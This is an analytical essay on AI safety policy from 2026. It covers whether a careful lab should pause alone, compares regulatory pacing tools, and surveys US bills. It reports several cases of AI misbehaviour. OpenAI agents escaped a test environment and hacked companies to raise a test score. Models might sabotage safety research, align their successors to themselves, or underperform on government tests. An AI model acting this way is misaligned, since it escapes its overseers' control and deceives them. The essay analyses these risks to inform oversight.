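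In reply, AI 2040 expresses confidence only that AI will transform the economy, not in the particular figures. The comparison with a lying witness is also too harsh, because a lie is evidence of dishonesty, whereas a forecaster can be wrong about growth and right about inspections. Even so, the plan needs that growth to pay for the dividend that is supposed to make mass unemployment bearable. Without the dividend, people who had lost their jobs might turn against the deal.

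The growth forecast and the danger of a race also both depend on AI soon being able to do nearly all human work. If that takes much longer than the group expects, the race will be slower and probably safer, and a point of probability moved to the slowdown will gain less than 0.47. The group's record offers some support for a slower timeline. When it graded *AI 2027*, it found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a race would take about 18 months instead of a year. Lifland expects the same length under domestic regulation, but the slower race would not necessarily be as safe as a regulated one, because competing companies could spend the extra months on capability.

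## Should one company stop alone? The dispute of autumn 2026

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree about how much safety one careful company could achieve. A related dispute is whether such a company should keep competing. It goes back to March 2023, when an open letter asked all AI developers to pause for at least six months before training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. No leading developer paused, but the debate that followed produced most of the arguments people still use.

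### The pause debate of 2023

Critics of the letter warned that a pause would let rivals catch up. One commenter on Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire* wrote that a halt by a single company would not be credible without assurances and would favour the least responsible developers. Critics also worried that chip-makers would keep producing during a pause, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. Another commenter thought that such a pause would delay powerful AI but shorten "crunch time", the most critical stretch of development.

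These objections apply to different kinds of pause. A company that stops alone risks losing its lead because the others keep advancing, and the chips it accumulates mostly help it return to the frontier. If every developer stops, nobody catches up, but unused compute accumulates and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends.

Belrose's main objection was that alignment research needs capable models to study. *AI pause will likely backfire* treats the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020 as a kind of natural pause. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy problems, and Belrose thinks the results were poor. The comparison is weaker now, because researchers in a pause that began in 2026 could still study that year's models, which they are far from understanding.

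Many people who opposed an immediate pause supported a conditional one, which would start when tests revealed a dangerous capability. They argued that a month of delay is more useful when researchers can study models close to the dangerous ones. They also thought companies and governments would tolerate only so much delay, so an early pause might make them less willing to stop later. The drawback is that a company has to keep its promise when it has the most to lose by stopping. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023, when it said it would stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

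Participants in the debate often confused mutual pauses with unilateral ones. In Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing that the US and China pause together, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter admits that China might refuse or cheat, but cannot get the opponent to discuss that possibility. Alexander's later argument also depends on distinguishing the two kinds of pause.

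### Alexander's case against stopping alone

On 31 October 2026 Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for a position that he believed had become the consensus among many people worried about AI. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, which says that those who take alignment seriously should act even if rivals carry on: companies should stop building advanced AI, their employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress at home. Alexander complains that SURA has no plan for what happens if rivals do carry on.

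Mowshowitz also summarises the argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. A global pause is the best option, and people should work for it.
2. It probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in futures without one.
3. In those futures, survival depends on companies that take alignment seriously and are in a position to act on it.
4. If those companies stop alone and their most worried employees quit, this fallback is lost.
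5. Stopping alone doesn't even help to bring about a global pause, and may make one less likely.
6. People should therefore campaign for a global pause and prepare the fallback at the same time.

The fallback is a version of spending a lead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes its stages in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up.

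Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four claims: that the fallback is almost hopeless, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help to win a pause. All of these except the claim that racing is wrong in itself concern facts.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that safety measures take money and time, which a company can spare only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also supports step 5, arguing that companies will listen to warnings only if they believe the people giving them want AI to go well, and that telling employees no decent person would work there destroys that belief. Mechanize, an AI company,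 sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.

Decker's objection to the timing revives the 2023 case for a conditional pause. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, partly because there are too few robots to keep an economy running without people, and so thinks a pause now would waste the lead. But Decker also says nobody will ever know that alignment is solved, so any pause would be permanent. This uncertainty is a problem for the fallback too, since a company using up its lead must also decide when its AI is safe enough to release. If the company can decide that without certainty, people can also decide to end a pause without certainty.

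### Mowshowitz on resignations and speed

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, accepts step 2, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that a movement that got every careful person to leave the AI companies would damage the fallback. But he doubts that this settles what any particular person should do. A few resignations might attract a lot of attention and leave nearly all the careful staff in place. He expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even the fallback, though he is unsure.

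This defends individual resignations better than it defends a company's decision to stop. There are only a few frontier companies, so losing one is a large change. Publicity alone is also not enough evidence for Mowshowitz's claim that quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works". When an Anthropic employee resigned in 2026, reporters covered the concerns behind it, but the CBS News headline was about the risk estimate from Hubinger, who had stayed at the company. Employees can apparently raise the alarm without leaving, at least while their employer tolerates it.

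Mowshowitz also argues that a careful company in the race uses up time that everyone needs, because each advance at the frontier brings dangerous AI closer, whoever makes it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve safety, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes that the example would still have some effect from there. Neither estimates how much Anthropic speeds up the field, and step 4 depends on that figure. If the other companies slowed down when Anthropic left, the world would lose a careful developer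 but gain some time.

### Irving's temporary pause

Irving, who had called for an immediate pause, objects that few people hold the position Alexander attacks. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research too. The company would move the staff to alignment and products, and would resume training if nobody followed.

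This answers step 4, since the company keeps its researchers and customers and gives up only part of its lead. It also answers part of Belrose's objection, because more people would work on alignment, and they could still study the company's latest models. Irving says Alexander concedes deep in *Against SURA* that his argument is aimed at a cruder kind of pause.

The company could instead promise to pause if its rivals do. This is safer in theory, because the company loses nothing if they refuse. Irving denies that it is always easier to arrange than pausing alone. Such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses alone can also define the pause to suit its own teams and projects and adjust the definition as others join, whereas a joint pause needs a shared definition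 before it can begin.

Under Irving's version, the evidence could still be ambiguous at the end. After three months, one rival might have postponed a training run and another might have called for legislation. The company would then have to decide whether anyone had followed, while its staff and investors pressed it to resume. It could fix a date and a test in advance, but a rival that knew the date could wait for it to pass.

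### Buterin, Pace and the lesser evil

Buterin objects that any company in the race could justify itself in the same way. He compares Alexander's fallback with a post by an American technology entrepreneur who openly wants to dominate. The tone is different, but he thinks the two plans amount to the same thing: powerful AI is dangerous, and we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do. Buterin has only medium confidence in his argument.

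The argument draws on an essay Alexander himself wrote in the 2010s, which distinguished symmetric weapons from asymmetric ones. Symmetric weapons, such as violence, work equally well for good and bad people, while asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, work better for those who are right. A technological lead is a symmetric weapon because it helps whoever has it. Buterin would judge a strategy by what would happen if everyone used it. If every developer that considered itself the most careful tried to get ahead, they would create the race they all say they fear.

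Alexander's reply, which Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, is that he also prefers bargains to races. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most worried about alignment. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree. He denies that the better side should then surrender, and he gives four analogies:

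- He thinks both American parties behave badly but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and would not ask them to drop out and let the Republicans win.
- He hates war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender, or its soldiers to desert.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not ask one to disarm while its enemies keep theirs.
- He dislikes Twitter but stays on it, because otherwise bad people would dominate public debate.

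Ben Pace replies with cases in which the better side creates the same danger as the worse one. In one, Mexican drug cartels prepare to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens builds a militia to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, two countries race to stockpile enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, each hoping to use the threat to take power. Pace also imagines someone whose employer moves from AI safety to building a doomsday device, on the grounds that its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's.

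Pace's cases match the AI race better in one respect, because even a careful company that wins the race has built a superintelligence that might kill everyone, whereas a Ukrainian victory would not endanger humanity. But the Mexican and nuclear cases put the reader in the place of a government that can stop both sides, and Alexander agrees that governments should do so. His argument is about what a company should do when no government will. Only the doomsday employer case puts the reader in that position, and the answer there depends on how much the better staff would reduce the danger. Leaving is a serious decision if they would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 10%, but the company has little excuse for joining if they would cut it only to 58%.

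Buterin's objection has a similar limit. A rule that careful companies should stop works well if every company obeys it, but the careful ones are the most likely to obey. His argument is strong evidence that a company should distrust its high opinion of itself, but it does not establish that all companies are equally dangerous.

### How large is the lead?

The fallback requires a lead long enough for useful safety work. Amodei says the leading US companies are usually a few months apart at most, and usually lead Chinese developers by no more than six months to a year (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it matters.

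These figures measure different leads. If Anthropic alone used its lead to work on safety, the relevant figure would be its lead over OpenAI, which is a few months at most. If all the leading US companies paused together, it would be their lead over China, which could be up to a year. So the value of the fallback depends heavily on whether the US companies could agree among themselves, and Alexander concedes that they might not.

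A longer lead would also make Irving's pause less damaging to the company that stops. A company that is three weeks ahead loses its lead within a month of stopping, but one that is nine months ahead can wait three months for a response and still be six months ahead.

### Do other companies follow?

No frontier company has stopped and openly invited its rivals to do the same, so nobody has tested Irving's proposal. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* is a fictional account of such a pause. Its author says in the comments that a pause would have a huge effect and that it is far from obvious that worse developers would move ahead. A commenter replies that the world might ignore the warning if the company had no clear proof of danger. The story helps explain how a pause might work, but it is not evidence that one would.

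OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company would suspend some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models. That pause began after a research model gained limited internet access, and it ended once OpenAI had strengthened its containment. Neither pause depended on what rivals did, and both were too short to show much about how rivals would respond to a longer one.

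On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He says that Anthropic acted to meet a higher safety standard and not in response to any incident, and he does not mention OpenAI's pauses. Those pauses might have made the delay easier. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn.

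There is better evidence that companies copy measures that require less sacrifice than a pause. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. In October Anthropic gave outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and a month later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. This order fits Amodei's account, although the White House had also encouraged such steps. However, a company that matches a pause gives up the chance to overtake the company that paused, while one that admits assessors can keep competing.

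### Would a company really spend its lead?

Step 3 assumes that a careful company would slow down when it mattered. Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped its 2023 commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. It gave its reasoning in later statements. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), the company called in June for a way to slow or pause development if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage, but warned that slowing down alone could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers continued. In September, Amodei (2026) argued similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI places it in the hands of authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless.

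This reasoning is consistent with Alexander's, but it creates a problem for him. The fallback requires a company to slow down while less careful rivals continue, and Anthropic says that slowing down in that situation could backfire. A large lead would remove the conflict, because the company could slow down and stay ahead, but with a lead of only a few weeks it would face the same argument against stopping as it does today.

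The six-week delay is the best evidence that Anthropic would give something up. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January so that it could improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be about half its lead.

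But research continued during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. Researchers can spend the six weeks improving algorithms and existing models, then train a better model in January than they could have in November. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway.

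The estimate also bears on Irving's proposal. A company that paused only its largest training runs might lose little if nobody followed, but rivals would have little reason to see the pause as a serious sacrifice. Pausing research as well would send a stronger signal, but the company would lose more. Anthropic's delay was narrower than either version Irving proposes.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Amodei also denies that the company's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But CA23 thinks its behaviour suggests that it is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and plans to use its lead to work on alignment,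 then finish the job and gamble on using the result to change the world. On Amodei's account, Anthropic is not trying to do what Alexander's fallback requires, while on CA23's it is trying but has very little lead to use.

On 18 November a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and that the organisers also cite the commitments Anthropic dropped in February. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed it, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress, so they can't all support SURA. Their number is little evidence of whether Anthropic would use up its lead. But the statement does increase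 the damage to Anthropic's reputation from breaking commitments, which gives the company some reason to keep the next one.

### When stopping alone would reduce the risk

Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* can show how these facts affect the decision. They give a 25% chance of avoiding misaligned takeover in a race, 40% if the leader spends its lead, and 72% under a verified slowdown. Let $s$ be the chance that a careful company which stays in the race really spends its lead. Let $q$ be the chance that its stopping brings about a slowdown that would not otherwise happen. If the company stays, the chance of avoiding takeover is $25 + 15s$ per cent. If it stops for good, the chance is $25 + 47q$ per cent. Stopping is better when

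$$q > \frac{15}{47}\,s \approx 0.32\,s$$

For Irving's pause, suppose that if no other company follows, the company resumes but has lost a fifth of what it would have achieved by using its lead. The table gives the value of $q$ above which each kind of pause reduces the risk.

| Chance that the company would spend its lead | $q$ needed if it stops for good | $q$ needed if it resumes when nobody follows |
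|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31.9% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 16.0% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 6.4% | 1.3% |

*AI 2040* gives a verified slowdown a 3–15% chance of happening at all. One company's exit seems unlikely to add 32 percentage points to that chance, so Alexander is probably right about a permanent stop by a company that would reliably spend its lead. Irving's pause would need to add only 1–9 points, which is much more plausible. Alexander and Irving therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

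These results depend on the estimates. The commenter who defended Anthropic's position on StanislavKrym's post supposed that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, and 60% if another company does. Even if a global slowdown raised the chance to 95%, Anthropic would need at least a 57% chance of causing one for a permanent stop to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks there is no hope without a slowdown should support a stop with any chance of causing one. The calculation also assumes that a careful company does not speed up the race by taking part. If it does, as Mowshowitz argues and Amodei partly concedes, a stop can be justified by a lower chance of success.

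Governments face a similar choice. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This is Irving's pause on a national scale, and it comes close to SURA's demand on countries, except that it includes a plan for what to do if negotiations fail. The US government can also wait longer for an answer than a company can, because the American lead over China is longer than the gaps between American companies.

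### Is it permissible to build at all?

None of these numbers matter to someone who thinks that building a technology that might kill everyone is simply wrong. SURA, as Alexander defines it, is the view that companies have a moral obligation to stop regardless of what their rivals do. Philosophers call such a view deontological because it holds that some acts are wrong even if they lead to better results. Mowshowitz says that he is not a deontologist but that building such a technology does seem wrong by deontological standards. He starts from the slightly weaker claim that a person helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. A good enough reason could therefore justify continuing, and the fallback is an attempt to provide one.

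A strict prohibition needs a threshold for how much risk is too much, since almost any powerful technology carries some. Amodei believes that the right choices can make AI's risks very small, and if a company were right about this, it would have a good answer to the objection. But according to the same commenter, Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at around 15–25%. Few moral views would permit a company to impose a risk that large on people who never agreed to it just because a competitor would impose a larger one.

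Alexander's analogies partly defend that kind of choice. Most people accept that a soldier may kill in a defensive war, although killing is normally wrong, and that a country may keep nuclear weapons while its enemies have them. Someone who believes in a duty not to build can answer that the soldier defends people against an attack, while the company creates part of the threat. The duty might also apply differently to different employees. A researcher who studies how to contain models is not building them in the ordinary sense, though the work may help the company continue. SURA asks both these researchers and the employees who build models to quit, so its defenders need either a broad definition of building or a separate argument that resignations work.

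Today, Irving and a supporter of the strict duty would both advise a company to stop training. If every rival were still training a few months later, Irving would see that as a reason to start again. The supporter of the duty would still advise the company not to train, because its own model would be as dangerous as before.

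## Pacing the frontier: choosing between regulatory instruments

A careful company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. A law removes that danger within one country because it slows every developer there together. In the second half of 2026, AI company employees, independent researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic all proposed rules or shared limits, which they call "pacing the frontier". They want AI development to continue, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. They disagree about what a regulator should measure.

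### From an open letter to competing proposals

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. In an open letter that month, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. More than 1,300 people signed, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

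The letter did not specify which tools to use. In August the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested four: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety work, a cap on the models that companies may use for AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The group had worked these out in about a week and called them tentative.

In September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months. He proposed that evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two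 now could greatly reduce the risk. In November he added principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies base shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal on 4 December but listed several faults in perplexity as a measure.

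### A temporary pause

The AI Futures Project's simplest rule would let companies use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers. Any chips they could not use that way would stand idle. Auditors would only have to check that nobody was training or testing new models, which is easier than judging whether a particular experiment is safe. The group thinks the US government could impose such a rule with almost no preparation.

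Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause by generating and saving training data, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. The group therefore sees the pause as a stopgap until regulators have a rule that lets training resume.

A pause also slows foreign rivals somewhat. Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and they use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American progress stopped, they would soon have nothing new to copy. But they would keep catching up, so a purely domestic pause uses up the American lead faster than any other rule.

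### Minimum shares of compute

Under the second rule, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making its models more capable. The AI Futures Project credits the idea of a safety share to Hubinger of Anthropic.

Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, because many experiments serve both purposes and the company understands them better than any official. The group would instead make companies publish the code and results of nearly everything they run on the safety share. A company that used those chips to improve its products would then pay the full cost of work that its competitors could also use. But companies would also keep their best methods out of experiments they had to publish, so the research might be less informative about the most dangerous systems. The group would allow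 some redactions and start with a share of about 5%, raising it only if the work proved useful.

A company could game the customer share differently, by selling access to a contractor that generates training data and then buying the data back. It could also train on its records of customers' conversations. The group would ban both practices and give auditors enough access to enforce the ban.

Even a company that obeys the rule will speed up again as it buys more chips. Suppose that a company uses half its compute for capability research before the rule and 5% afterwards, a tenfold cut. If its total compute doubles every year, that 5% will match the amount it used before the rule after about 3.3 years. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities, about as much as another 5% of compute would. The cut is then fivefold, and growth in compute offsets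 it in 2.3 years, even if algorithms do not improve.

The group would therefore have the government test the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares based on the results. A company could train a model to do badly on those tests. Auditors might catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by checking the company's research records for signs of deception.

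This rule does less than a pause to keep American technology from rivals. Companies would serve more customers, exposing more outputs that could be used for distillation, and Chinese researchers could read the published safety work. Some of this sharing would be welcome because safer Chinese models are good for everyone, but the published code might also contain ideas for making models more capable.

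### A cap on the models that do AI research

The third rule targets the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still sell newer models to customers.

The rule's main attraction is that it would stop the newest and least understood model from sabotaging safety research or training its successor to share its goals. It also slows development most when AI is improving itself fastest. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up research have less reason to object, because on their view the delay would have little downside. Minimum compute shares, by contrast, add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project cares most about the later period, when mistakes are more dangerous and AIs can do more useful safety work.

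To enforce the cap, auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether it was helping with AI research, which is hard when the same model writes software for the whole company. Exceptions for safety research would make the rule less burdensome but easier to abuse. The rule would also need to define how the nine months are counted, because a company could keep improving an old model through small updates and claim that it still dated from the original training run. Restarting the count at every substantial update would close this loophole.

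Under the cap, a Chinese competitor with a customer account could use a new American model for AI research months before the American company that made it could. The US could forbid customers to use new models this way, but it would have trouble detecting violations abroad.

### A ceiling on risk

Speed is only a rough guide to danger, because a slow company with poor security may be more dangerous than a fast one with good safeguards. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers a rule that limits risk directly. Several outside organisations would get the same access to a company as its employees. They would estimate the chance that its work would cause an existential catastrophe over a given period, and combine their estimates in a weighted average. The company would have to keep that average below a ceiling, such as 1% a month.

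A company could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety. It would also benefit from taking safety measures that the other rules ignore. For example, if it caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, withdrawing the model would do more good than slowing all research by a fixed amount. Companies might agree to use safer algorithms that were only a tenth as efficient, because this would lower each company's measured risk.

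The 1% figure comes from an example. The AI Futures Project supposes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% risk of takeover. It supposes that the ceiling could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three frontier companies, each running a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total is

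$$1-(1-0.01)^{3\times 18} \approx 42\%$$

But the rule is meant to lengthen the dangerous period. If it added a year, three companies at the ceiling would run a total risk of 60%, as would five companies over the original 18 months. To keep the total at 40% for three companies over 30 months, the ceiling would have to fall to about 0.57%. A regulator should therefore limit the total risk and divide that limit among companies and months. Otherwise, a longer slowdown could make catastrophe more likely.

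Any of these ceilings would be very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The project accepts a much higher risk from AI because it expects that unregulated companies would run even greater risks and that China would continue if the US stopped.

The estimates are the weakest part of the proposal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a risk report on several companies without giving probabilities. Even people who work together can disagree widely, as Kokotajlo and Greenblatt do about the risk of a race. A government could loosen the rule without changing the official ceiling by choosing more optimistic assessors, or punish a company by choosing pessimistic ones. The companies would also lobby the assessors. Compute shares are cruder, but an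 official who ignored a violation would be easier to catch.

The AI Futures Project would have the US tighten the ceiling if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. This protects the American lead, but it could set off a race to weaken the rules if each country took the other's progress as a reason to accept more risk.

### A limit measured by perplexity

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is when it does so. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, its perplexity is

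$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose the model gave the next four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone guessing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Researchers usually report the logarithm, which they call the loss. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the figures OpenAI released. The last column converts them to perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

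| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so progress at prediction is what to track. Small changes in the loss, which measures prediction error, can accompany large changes in what a model can do. Companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. This would be a conditional pause, and its effect would depend largely on how demanding the milestones were.

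A loss limit has a clear advantage over the compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty, which have to shrink as algorithms improve. A model trained with a better algorithm has a lower loss, so a loss limit already accounts for the improvement. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

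Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives two examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability measure Anthropic used. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the less capable model.

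Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat easily. A company could change how it trains a model to raise the reported loss without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to spend more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

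Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone, and loss remains useful if another measure is added to address the first objection. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Cheating is a more serious problem, because companies can distort these other measures too. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce its figures, because OpenAI tests its models on its internal code. A common limit would need inspectors to run the test and a shared test text, kept secret so that no company could train on it.

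OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss figures voluntarily, but they have not agreed on a limit or a penalty. Foreign companies would be free to ignore any such agreement. They would also learn how far ahead the Americans were, a drawback that Pachocki says OpenAI considered before publishing its figures.

Altman and Brockman's broader plan does not set a final level. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI while preserving human control. In a 2026 commentary on the essay, the education researcher Stephen Downes called its evolving limits a fancy way of saying there are none. This overstates the point, because a company that had to meet a demanding safety standard before each step might wait a long time. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether a limit would ever delay development.

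### Which bills and laws would slow development

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. New York and California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and Illinois (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026) already have their own laws.

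| Bill or law | Status | Main requirements | Power over the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Federal evaluations, without binding safety standards | Can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Can delay or refuse releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions | Can limit how fast capabilities grow |
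| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to the other states, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |

Only the SAFE AI Act would give the government explicit power to pace development. The MONITOR Act would slow the arrival of new products, and a company that could not sell a model might invest less in the next one. But the company could still use the model for its own research while it waited for approval. If the main danger is AI that speeds up AI research, the MONITOR Act would regulate too late. It could also make the public's view of AI more out of date, because the strongest models would stay inside the companies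 for longer. Under the cap on research models, the public would get new models before companies could use them to build successors.

The FRONTIER Act might slow development in a particular case, if officials found a model dangerous enough to block. The state laws only make companies disclose information and, in Illinois, submit to audits. Their penalties are small. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above \$500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is \$1 million, or less than 0.2% of that revenue. These disclosures and audits are still useful for pacing, because a regulator needs incident reports and people who know how to audit a frontier company to set a risk ceiling.

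Timing may matter as much as legal powers. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Members of the AI Futures Project give median estimates between 2027 and 2030 for when AI will be able to automate all coding, and they are confident that aggressive pacing should start by then. Some would start it now, while others think starting now would make little difference or be only slightly good. All want immediate trials, especially of reserving 5–20% of compute for safety research, so that auditors can gain experience before they need it.

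The trials could begin before Congress acts, but compulsory rules may need new legislation. Such legislation has mostly stalled, and President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thinks this might change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, although the White House may still resist.

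### Does regulation give up a lead?

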